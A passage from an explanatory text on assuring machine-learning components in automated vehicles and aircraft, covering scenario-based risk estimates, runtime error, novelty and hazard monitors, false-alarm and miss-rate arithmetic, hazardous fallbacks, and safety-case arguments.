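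The difference arose because the team had varied the angle only at low speed. In the formula used to generate the artificial data, the angle has no effect at low speed but a large effect at high speed. The second method needed only 96 runs and gave more precise results. Analysts who list triggering conditions one by one, as most tables do, can make the same mistake, so at least some tests should combine conditions.

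The team then stages the scenario on a test track. It draws the positions and speeds from data recorded by BMW's customer cars, so that common situations appear more often than rare ones. It also records the raw sensor data so that engineers can test new software versions without staging the encounters again. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to the data for the final check, since a team that keeps adjusting its software to the same recordings will eventually overfit to them.

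Finally, a simulation combines the measurements. In the example, it generates 100,000 encounters and gives a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. With one encounter every 50 hours, that is about 1.1 such injuries per million hours. The corresponding figure for human drivers in the example is 0.15, so this scenario alone makes the car more than seven times as dangerous as a human driver.

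The simulation also shows that most of the risk arises when the car is travelling fast, because the sensors then react late and the car needs more room to stop. More accurate braking would hardly reduce the risk. In the recorded data, vehicles usually block the lane when the neighbouring lane is congested, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. This lowers the risk to an acceptable level without any improvement to the learned components.

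The calculated risk includes the sensors' misses and measurement errors but not ordinary software faults, because engineers have no accepted way to measure how likely those are. For those faults, BMW relies on the development rules of ISO 26262. Werling and colleagues concede that developers may have overlooked a scenario and that traffic may change, and they recommend watching the cars after release. They report that the Personal Pilot L3 is performing as expected on the road but publish no figures, so outsiders cannot compare its predicted risk with its record.

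## Choosing runtime monitors and fallbacks

BMW's framework reduces the testing a car needs, but some hazardous states remain that practical testing cannot show to be rare enough. For these, engineers can add a runtime monitor, which checks the learned component during operation and triggers a fallback when it detects or predicts danger. A fallback is a safer behaviour, such as switching to a simpler controller or making a controlled stop.

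### Which hazardous states need a monitor

Suppose a team can complete 3,000 independent hours of test driving. If no hazardous output occurs, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of hazardous outputs is below about one per 1,000 hours. If the safety limit is one per million hours, a monitor and its fallback have to provide the remaining 1,000-fold reduction.

Monitors are also useful when conditions differ from the training data, as in the unexpected modes that Smith and colleagues describe, because developers cannot test for conditions they have not anticipated.

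A monitor can't help with every hazardous state. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs at least 12 m to stop, so an alarm comes too late if a person steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead. If no sensor can detect a cyclist, the monitor has nothing to react to. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, add that engineers must be able to describe a region of operation that is safe, wide enough to be useful, and easier to assure than the learned component itself.

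### Wrong output, unfamiliar input and approaching danger

An error monitor checks for signs that a component's output is wrong, such as a box that jumps across the image. A novelty monitor compares the input with the training data and raises an alarm if, for example, an image is unusually dark. A hazard monitor estimates whether the whole system is about to enter a hazardous state.

Sharifi and colleagues give an example in which these monitors should disagree. A car's detector mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck, and the car keeps a safe distance from it. An error monitor is right to raise an alarm, because the label is wrong. A hazard monitor is right not to, because the car is in no danger of hitting the carriage. The opposite happens at the roadworks described earlier, where the lane estimator accurately measures its distance to an outdated line:

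| Situation | Error monitor | Novelty monitor | Hazard monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriage taken for a truck, at a safe distance | Alarm | Alarm, if the training data had few carriages | No alarm |
| Car follows an outdated lane marking | No alarm | Alarm, if the training data had few roadworks | Alarm, if it has the position of the current lane |

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes several monitors built for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the permitted approach, so it can't detect fog. A novelty monitor compares each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are) with those of the training images. An error monitor compares values from the network's last layer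 with the values that accompanied correct detections in training.

Dario and colleagues stress that an unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong output. A network may find the runway in an image unlike any it was trained on, and miss it in one that looks ordinary. Even a monitor that measured novelty perfectly would therefore reject some correct outputs and accept some wrong ones. SMIRK's detector of unfamiliar inputs, for example, rejected images of a construction worker whom the pedestrian detector had found.

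### Catching errors without catching hazards

A monitor that catches many errors may still miss the dangerous ones. Salvi and colleagues scored five monitors on street images, once for catching any missed object and once for catching only a missed car in the region directly ahead. They reported the share of all images that were dangerous and rejected (safety gain), dangerous and accepted (residual hazard), or harmless and rejected (availability cost). Their figures for the car ahead give the following percentages:

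| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Harmless images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Random guesses | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Fuzzy rules, the monitor that Salvi and colleagues propose | 0% | 3% |

The neural network has the highest figure in the first column, 85%, but this is hardly better than chance. It rejected 77% of images, and a monitor that rejected that many at random would catch about 77% of the dangerous misses. The test appears to have contained only about 13 such misses, so 85% means 11 of 13. None of the other monitors clearly beat guessing either. All of them judged an image by general conditions such as weather, time of day and contrast, which are weak evidence of whether the detector has missed a particular car.

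Salvi and colleagues favour their own monitor because it rarely interrupts the car, and they attribute its low safety gain to operating conditions that already suited the detector. But their monitor caught none of the dangerous misses, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would have done the same without interrupting the car.

### Forecasting how far an aircraft will stray

After their work on the hazard boundary, Sharifi and colleagues built a hazard monitor that needs no access to the learned component's training data or internal values. In their main case study, an aircraft taxis along a runway. A neural network called TinyTaxiNet estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off, and a controller steers accordingly. The aircraft must stay within 5 m of the centreline, so the safety metric is:

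**safety metric = actual distance from the centreline − 5 m**

At 3 m from the centreline, the metric is −2 m. A value of zero or more is a violation.

Once a second, the monitor takes in the metric and the network's estimates for the previous 9 seconds, along with the time of day, the cloud cover, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It then forecasts the metric for each of the next 3 seconds. Sharifi and colleagues chose 3 seconds because a person needs at least that long to take over a vehicle travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h).

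The forecast is a probability distribution, and the monitor can use a value from its upper tail, such as the 99.5th percentile. If the forecasts are accurate, the true metric exceeds that value once in 200 times. Suppose the median forecast is −1.2 m and the 99.5th percentile is +0.3 m. The aircraft will probably stay within the limit, but the monitor raises an alarm because the 99.5th percentile is over it.

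Sharifi and colleagues ran 1,996 taxiing scenarios of about 200 seconds each in the flight simulator X-Plane. They also set a limit of 5° on the heading error. In the second case study, a neural network steered a simulated car along a track in clear weather, fog, rain and snow, also with a limit of 5 m from the centreline. This study had only 175 recordings, averaging 17.5 seconds each.

They compared four forecasting models. DeepAR forecasts one second at a time and builds each step on the last, while the other three forecast the whole period at once. In the table, the first figure is the share of violations that the model predicted, and the second is the share of its alarms that were correct, both at the 99.5th percentile:

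| Model | Aircraft, distance | Aircraft, heading | Car, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 96.6% / 96.7% | 56.4% / 26.1% | 95.5% / 50.5% |
| DeepAR | 100% / 71.2% | 74.6% / 11.8% | 91.1% / 61.0% |
| MQCNN | 97.9% / 95.6% | 73.8% / 24.9% | 98.5% / 46.0% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) | 100% / 92.4% | 93.2% / 30.8% | 98.5% / 60.5% |

TFT was the best overall. It missed 729 violations of the aircraft's distance limit and raised 348 false alarms when using the middle of the distribution. With the 99.5th percentile, it missed 17 violations but raised 4,026 false alarms.

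The results for the aircraft's distance are less impressive than they look. In many runs, the network mistook an imaginary line parallel to the centreline for the centreline, and the aircraft followed that line more than 5 m off course. The published figures imply an average of about 47 forecasts with a violation in each run that had any, roughly all the forecasts in the part of the run used for testing. Most of these aircraft must therefore have already been outside the limit when the monitor predicted a violation. A rule that assumed the distance would stay the same might have done almost as well, but Sharifi and colleagues did not test one.

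The heading results are a better guide to how much warning the monitor gives, because heading violations were brief, with only about five such forecasts per affected run. TFT still predicted 93% of them, but about 70% of its alarms were false.

A 3-second forecast also leaves little time to act. A pilot who takes 3 seconds to react begins to correct the course just as the aircraft crosses the limit. The team could use a longer forecast, but the forecasts were less accurate at 12 seconds. It could instead set the alarm at 4 m or have the aircraft brake automatically.

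TFT needed about 2 milliseconds per forecast and at most 700 MB of memory. DeepAR took 10 milliseconds or more for some 12-second forecasts, which is too slow for a controller that issues a new command every 10 milliseconds. Sharifi and colleagues measured these times on a data-centre processor, and an aircraft's onboard computer would probably be slower.

### Checking only what lies in the vehicle's path

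Engineers can also make an error monitor more relevant to safety by limiting the area it checks. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that calculates a zone around the vehicle from the vehicle's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. Within that zone, it compares the outputs of several perception models, including each object's class, distance and bounding box size. If the differences exceed tolerances set in the hazard analysis, the vehicle switches from its most advanced perception to a more basic picture of its surroundings.

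Whether this monitor raises an alarm for the carriage depends on its tolerances. If one model outputs a truck and another outputs a carriage at the same distance, a strict tolerance on class causes an alarm, but a tolerance on distance alone does not. If every model misses a person, their outputs agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a method that corrects a perception component's output instead of switching the component off. The method uses data to estimate which true situations could have produced each output. In 54 simulated driving scenarios, a car with perfect perception was always safe. With learned perception alone, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in 45 of them. The correction made 33 of these safe and caused no new failures. In the other 12, the true situation was outside the range the method had learned,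 so its safety guarantee did not apply. A monitor or correction that learns from data can therefore fail, like the component it protects, in situations its data did not cover.

### How many hazards may a monitor miss?

If the fallback always works, the remaining risk is a product of two numbers:

**remaining hazards per hour = hazardous outputs per hour × chance that the monitor misses one**

In the example at the start, tests put the rate of hazardous outputs at no more than one per 1,000 hours, and the safety limit is one per million hours. The monitor may therefore miss at most 1 in 1,000 hazardous outputs.

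The calculation has to use the monitor's chance of a miss when the component has already failed, which can be much higher than its average miss rate. Suppose 5% of the hazardous outputs occur when low sun blinds the camera, and the monitor uses the same camera. If the monitor misses all of those and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, it misses about 5.1% overall. With 1,000 hazardous outputs per million hours, about 51 go undetected, and the limit is 1. Improving the monitor in other conditions can't bring that number below 50, but giving the monitor a radar might.

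As with BMW's three sensors, adding more sensors helps only to the extent that they fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, at least three of them will detect 99.1% of objects. If 5% of objects are invisible to all five, a majority can detect at most 95%.

A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is also hard to demonstrate. By the same rule as for other tests, the monitor has to catch all of about 3,000 independent hazardous outputs. Test drives would take about three million hours to produce that many, so the team has to create them in simulation or by inserting errors. The 13 or so dangerous misses in Salvi and colleagues' test were far too few to demonstrate such a rate.

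### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

A vehicle monitor that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If 0.1% of them are false alarms, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. If a hazardous output occurs once every 1,000 hours, the monitor raises about 36,000 false alarms for each hazardous output. To limit false alarms to one every 100 hours, at most 1 in 3.6 million decisions can be a false alarm.

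Simple novelty monitors can easily raise far more false alarms than this. Dario and colleagues' monitor rejects an image if any of its four properties is extreme. If engineers set each limit to exclude 1% of ordinary images, the monitor could reject up to 4% of them, or 1,440 an hour.

Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the fallback starts. A false alarm may repeat because its cause, such as an odd shadow, may still be there in the next image, so the team has to measure how long false alarms last. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would almost never happen at a rate of 0.1%. Waiting for two more decisions also delays the fallback by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 m.

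### Why a component may fail more often than the vehicle may crash

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) calculates how component failures lead to accidents. Its model switches between normal driving and road hazards, which are dangerous situations such as closing in on the vehicle ahead. The vehicle may recognise a hazard at once, recognise it late or overlook it, and then either returns to normal driving or has an accident.

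One estimate of how often such situations occur comes from recordings of German motorway traffic. Under a broad definition, a hazard exists whenever a collision is possible within 5 seconds if the vehicles ahead and behind behave unfavourably. Such hazards last about 4 seconds on average, with an average gap of 18 seconds between them, so roughly 160 occur per hour.

The accident target, based on human drivers, is one severe accident per 100,000 hours. If the perception system misses 1 hazard in 10,000, it misses one about every 62 hours, which is 1,600 times as often as the target allows accidents. Under the model's assumptions, however, only about 1 in 9,000 of these misses leads to an accident, because the vehicle usually detects the hazard a moment later or the hazard disappears. The resulting rate is about 1.8 accidents per million hours, well within the target of 10 per million.

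A perception system can therefore fail much more often than the vehicle is allowed to crash. In the model, a missed object matters only during a road hazard, and even then it is usually harmless. How much more often the system can fail depends on the share of oversights that lead to an accident, which Popov and colleagues had to assume. If that share were 1 in 100, the same perception system would exceed the target 16-fold.

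The modelled accident rate is more sensitive to wrong responses to hazards the vehicle has recognised. If 1 in a million recognised hazards ends in an accident, there are 160 accidents per million hours, or 16 times the target. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety monitors must be more reliable than 10⁻⁶. To meet the target, no more than about 6 in 100 million recognised hazards could end in an accident. But the monitor does not have to achieve this alone, because such an accident normally requires both the planner and the monitor to fail. If the planner responds wrongly to 1 hazard in 1,000, the monitor can miss about 1 in 16,000 of those errors and the vehicle will still meet the target.

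*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to different speeds and to intersections. Perception failures did the most harm during fast driving between intersections, which suggests using the best monitor there. But the newer model covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles and counts every accident below 15 m/s (54 km/h) as minor. If it included pedestrians, slow driving through intersections would probably matter more.

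### A fallback can create hazards

Whether stopping is a safe fallback depends on where and how the vehicle stops. A car travelling at 100 km/h that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs 9.3 seconds and 129 m to stop. A 3-second warning is too short for that. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 3.5 seconds, but the driver behind has much less time to react. Either way, the car ends up stationary in a lane where others are driving at 100 km/h.

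A team can analyse the fallback like any other control action. For a driverless car whose fallback is to stop in its lane, the table could begin like this:

| Unsafe form of the stop | Situation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The car is on a railway crossing | A train hits the car |
| Given | The car is in front of a fire station | A fire engine is delayed |
| Mistimed | The monitor raises the alarm after the car is too close to a person to stop | The car hits the person |
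| Stopped too soon | The alarm clears because the person has left the camera's view | The car drives into the person |

Each row leads to a requirement. For the first, the car might have to clear a railway crossing before it stops. For the last, the car might need evidence that the road is clear, not just the absence of an alarm, before it moves again. The San Francisco robotaxi that pulled over with a person underneath shows that pulling over needs the same analysis.

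Handing control to a person or a simpler controller creates other hazards. The driver may be asleep, or may need more time to take over than the monitor's forecast provides. A simpler controller may depend on the same dirty camera that caused the alarm. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest planning for the loss of every sensor, for example by ensuring the vehicle can always slow down and stop without new information. They also warn that recovery actions that start too easily make the system less stable and the learned component less useful.

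False alarms belong in the risk calculation too, because each one starts a fallback that nobody needed:

**accidents per hour ≈ hazardous outputs per hour × (chance that the monitor misses + chance that the fallback fails) + false alarms per hour × chance that a needless fallback causes an accident**

Suppose there is one hazardous output per 1,000 hours, and the monitor and the fallback each fail 1 time in 1,000. The first part of the formula gives 2 accidents per million hours. With 36 false alarms an hour, of which 1 in a million causes an accident, the second part adds 36. The monitor has reduced the risk from 1,000 accidents per million hours to 38, but false alarms now cause 36 of those. The team should therefore reduce the false alarms, or choose a fallback that is less likely to cause an accident when triggered by one, before it tries to catch more hazardous outputs.

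Popov and colleagues found that false alarms barely affected safety in the 2022 model. They assumed that at most 1 false alarm in 100,000 leads to an accident and that false alarms are much rarer than 36 an hour. Their result therefore doesn't apply to a vehicle that brakes needlessly every couple of minutes.

### What to argue about a monitored component

The safety case has to cover the component, the monitor and the fallback together. The template by Bloomfield and colleagues contains a claim for each of them and a further claim that their combination gives the system the required safety property. They also recommend looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. For the taxiing aircraft, an engineer could fill in the template like this:

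| Claim | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The network estimates the aircraft's position well enough | Tests on runways that the training data did not include | The network follows an imaginary line |
| The monitor detects danger in time | Tests that start with the aircraft inside the limit | Most predicted violations had already begun |
| The fallback makes the aircraft safe | Braking tests on wet and dry runways | Another aircraft is about to land on the runway |
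| The combination keeps the aircraft within 5 m | Analysis of failures that the parts could share | A GPS error hides the deviation from the monitor |

The last claim is the hardest to support, because good evidence for each part doesn't show that the parts work together. The monitor can detect the imaginary line because it gets the aircraft's position from GPS rather than the camera. If engineers later let the network use GPS too, a single GPS fault could cause errors in both, even though each still passes its own tests.

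Bloomfield and colleagues divide the claim about the monitor among three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks the operating conditions, a health guard checks the learned component's internal state, and a behaviour guard checks whether inputs and outputs stay within set limits. Each needs its own argument because each has different gaps. One health guard slightly changes the most influential parts of an input and checks whether the output stays the same. This detects unstable answers, but not a wrong answer that the network gives to every version of an unfamiliar image. A behaviour guard may accept an unstable output if every value is within the limits.

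The guards in the example don't use machine learning, because engineers need more confidence in a guard than in the component it checks. The forecasting monitor does use it, since TFT is a neural network. An engineer could combine this monitor with a fixed rule that brakes the aircraft whenever GPS shows it more than 4 m from the centreline. The safety argument could then rest mainly on the rule, which is much easier to verify, while the forecast provides earlier warnings.

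The argument also has to remain valid after updates. Some networks output a confidence value with each answer, and a guard can reject answers whose confidence is below a threshold. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this value is not a probability, so developers have to find the threshold by testing and set it again whenever they change the model. If they retrain the network and keep the old threshold, the guard may miss more hazards than before, even if the network has improved.
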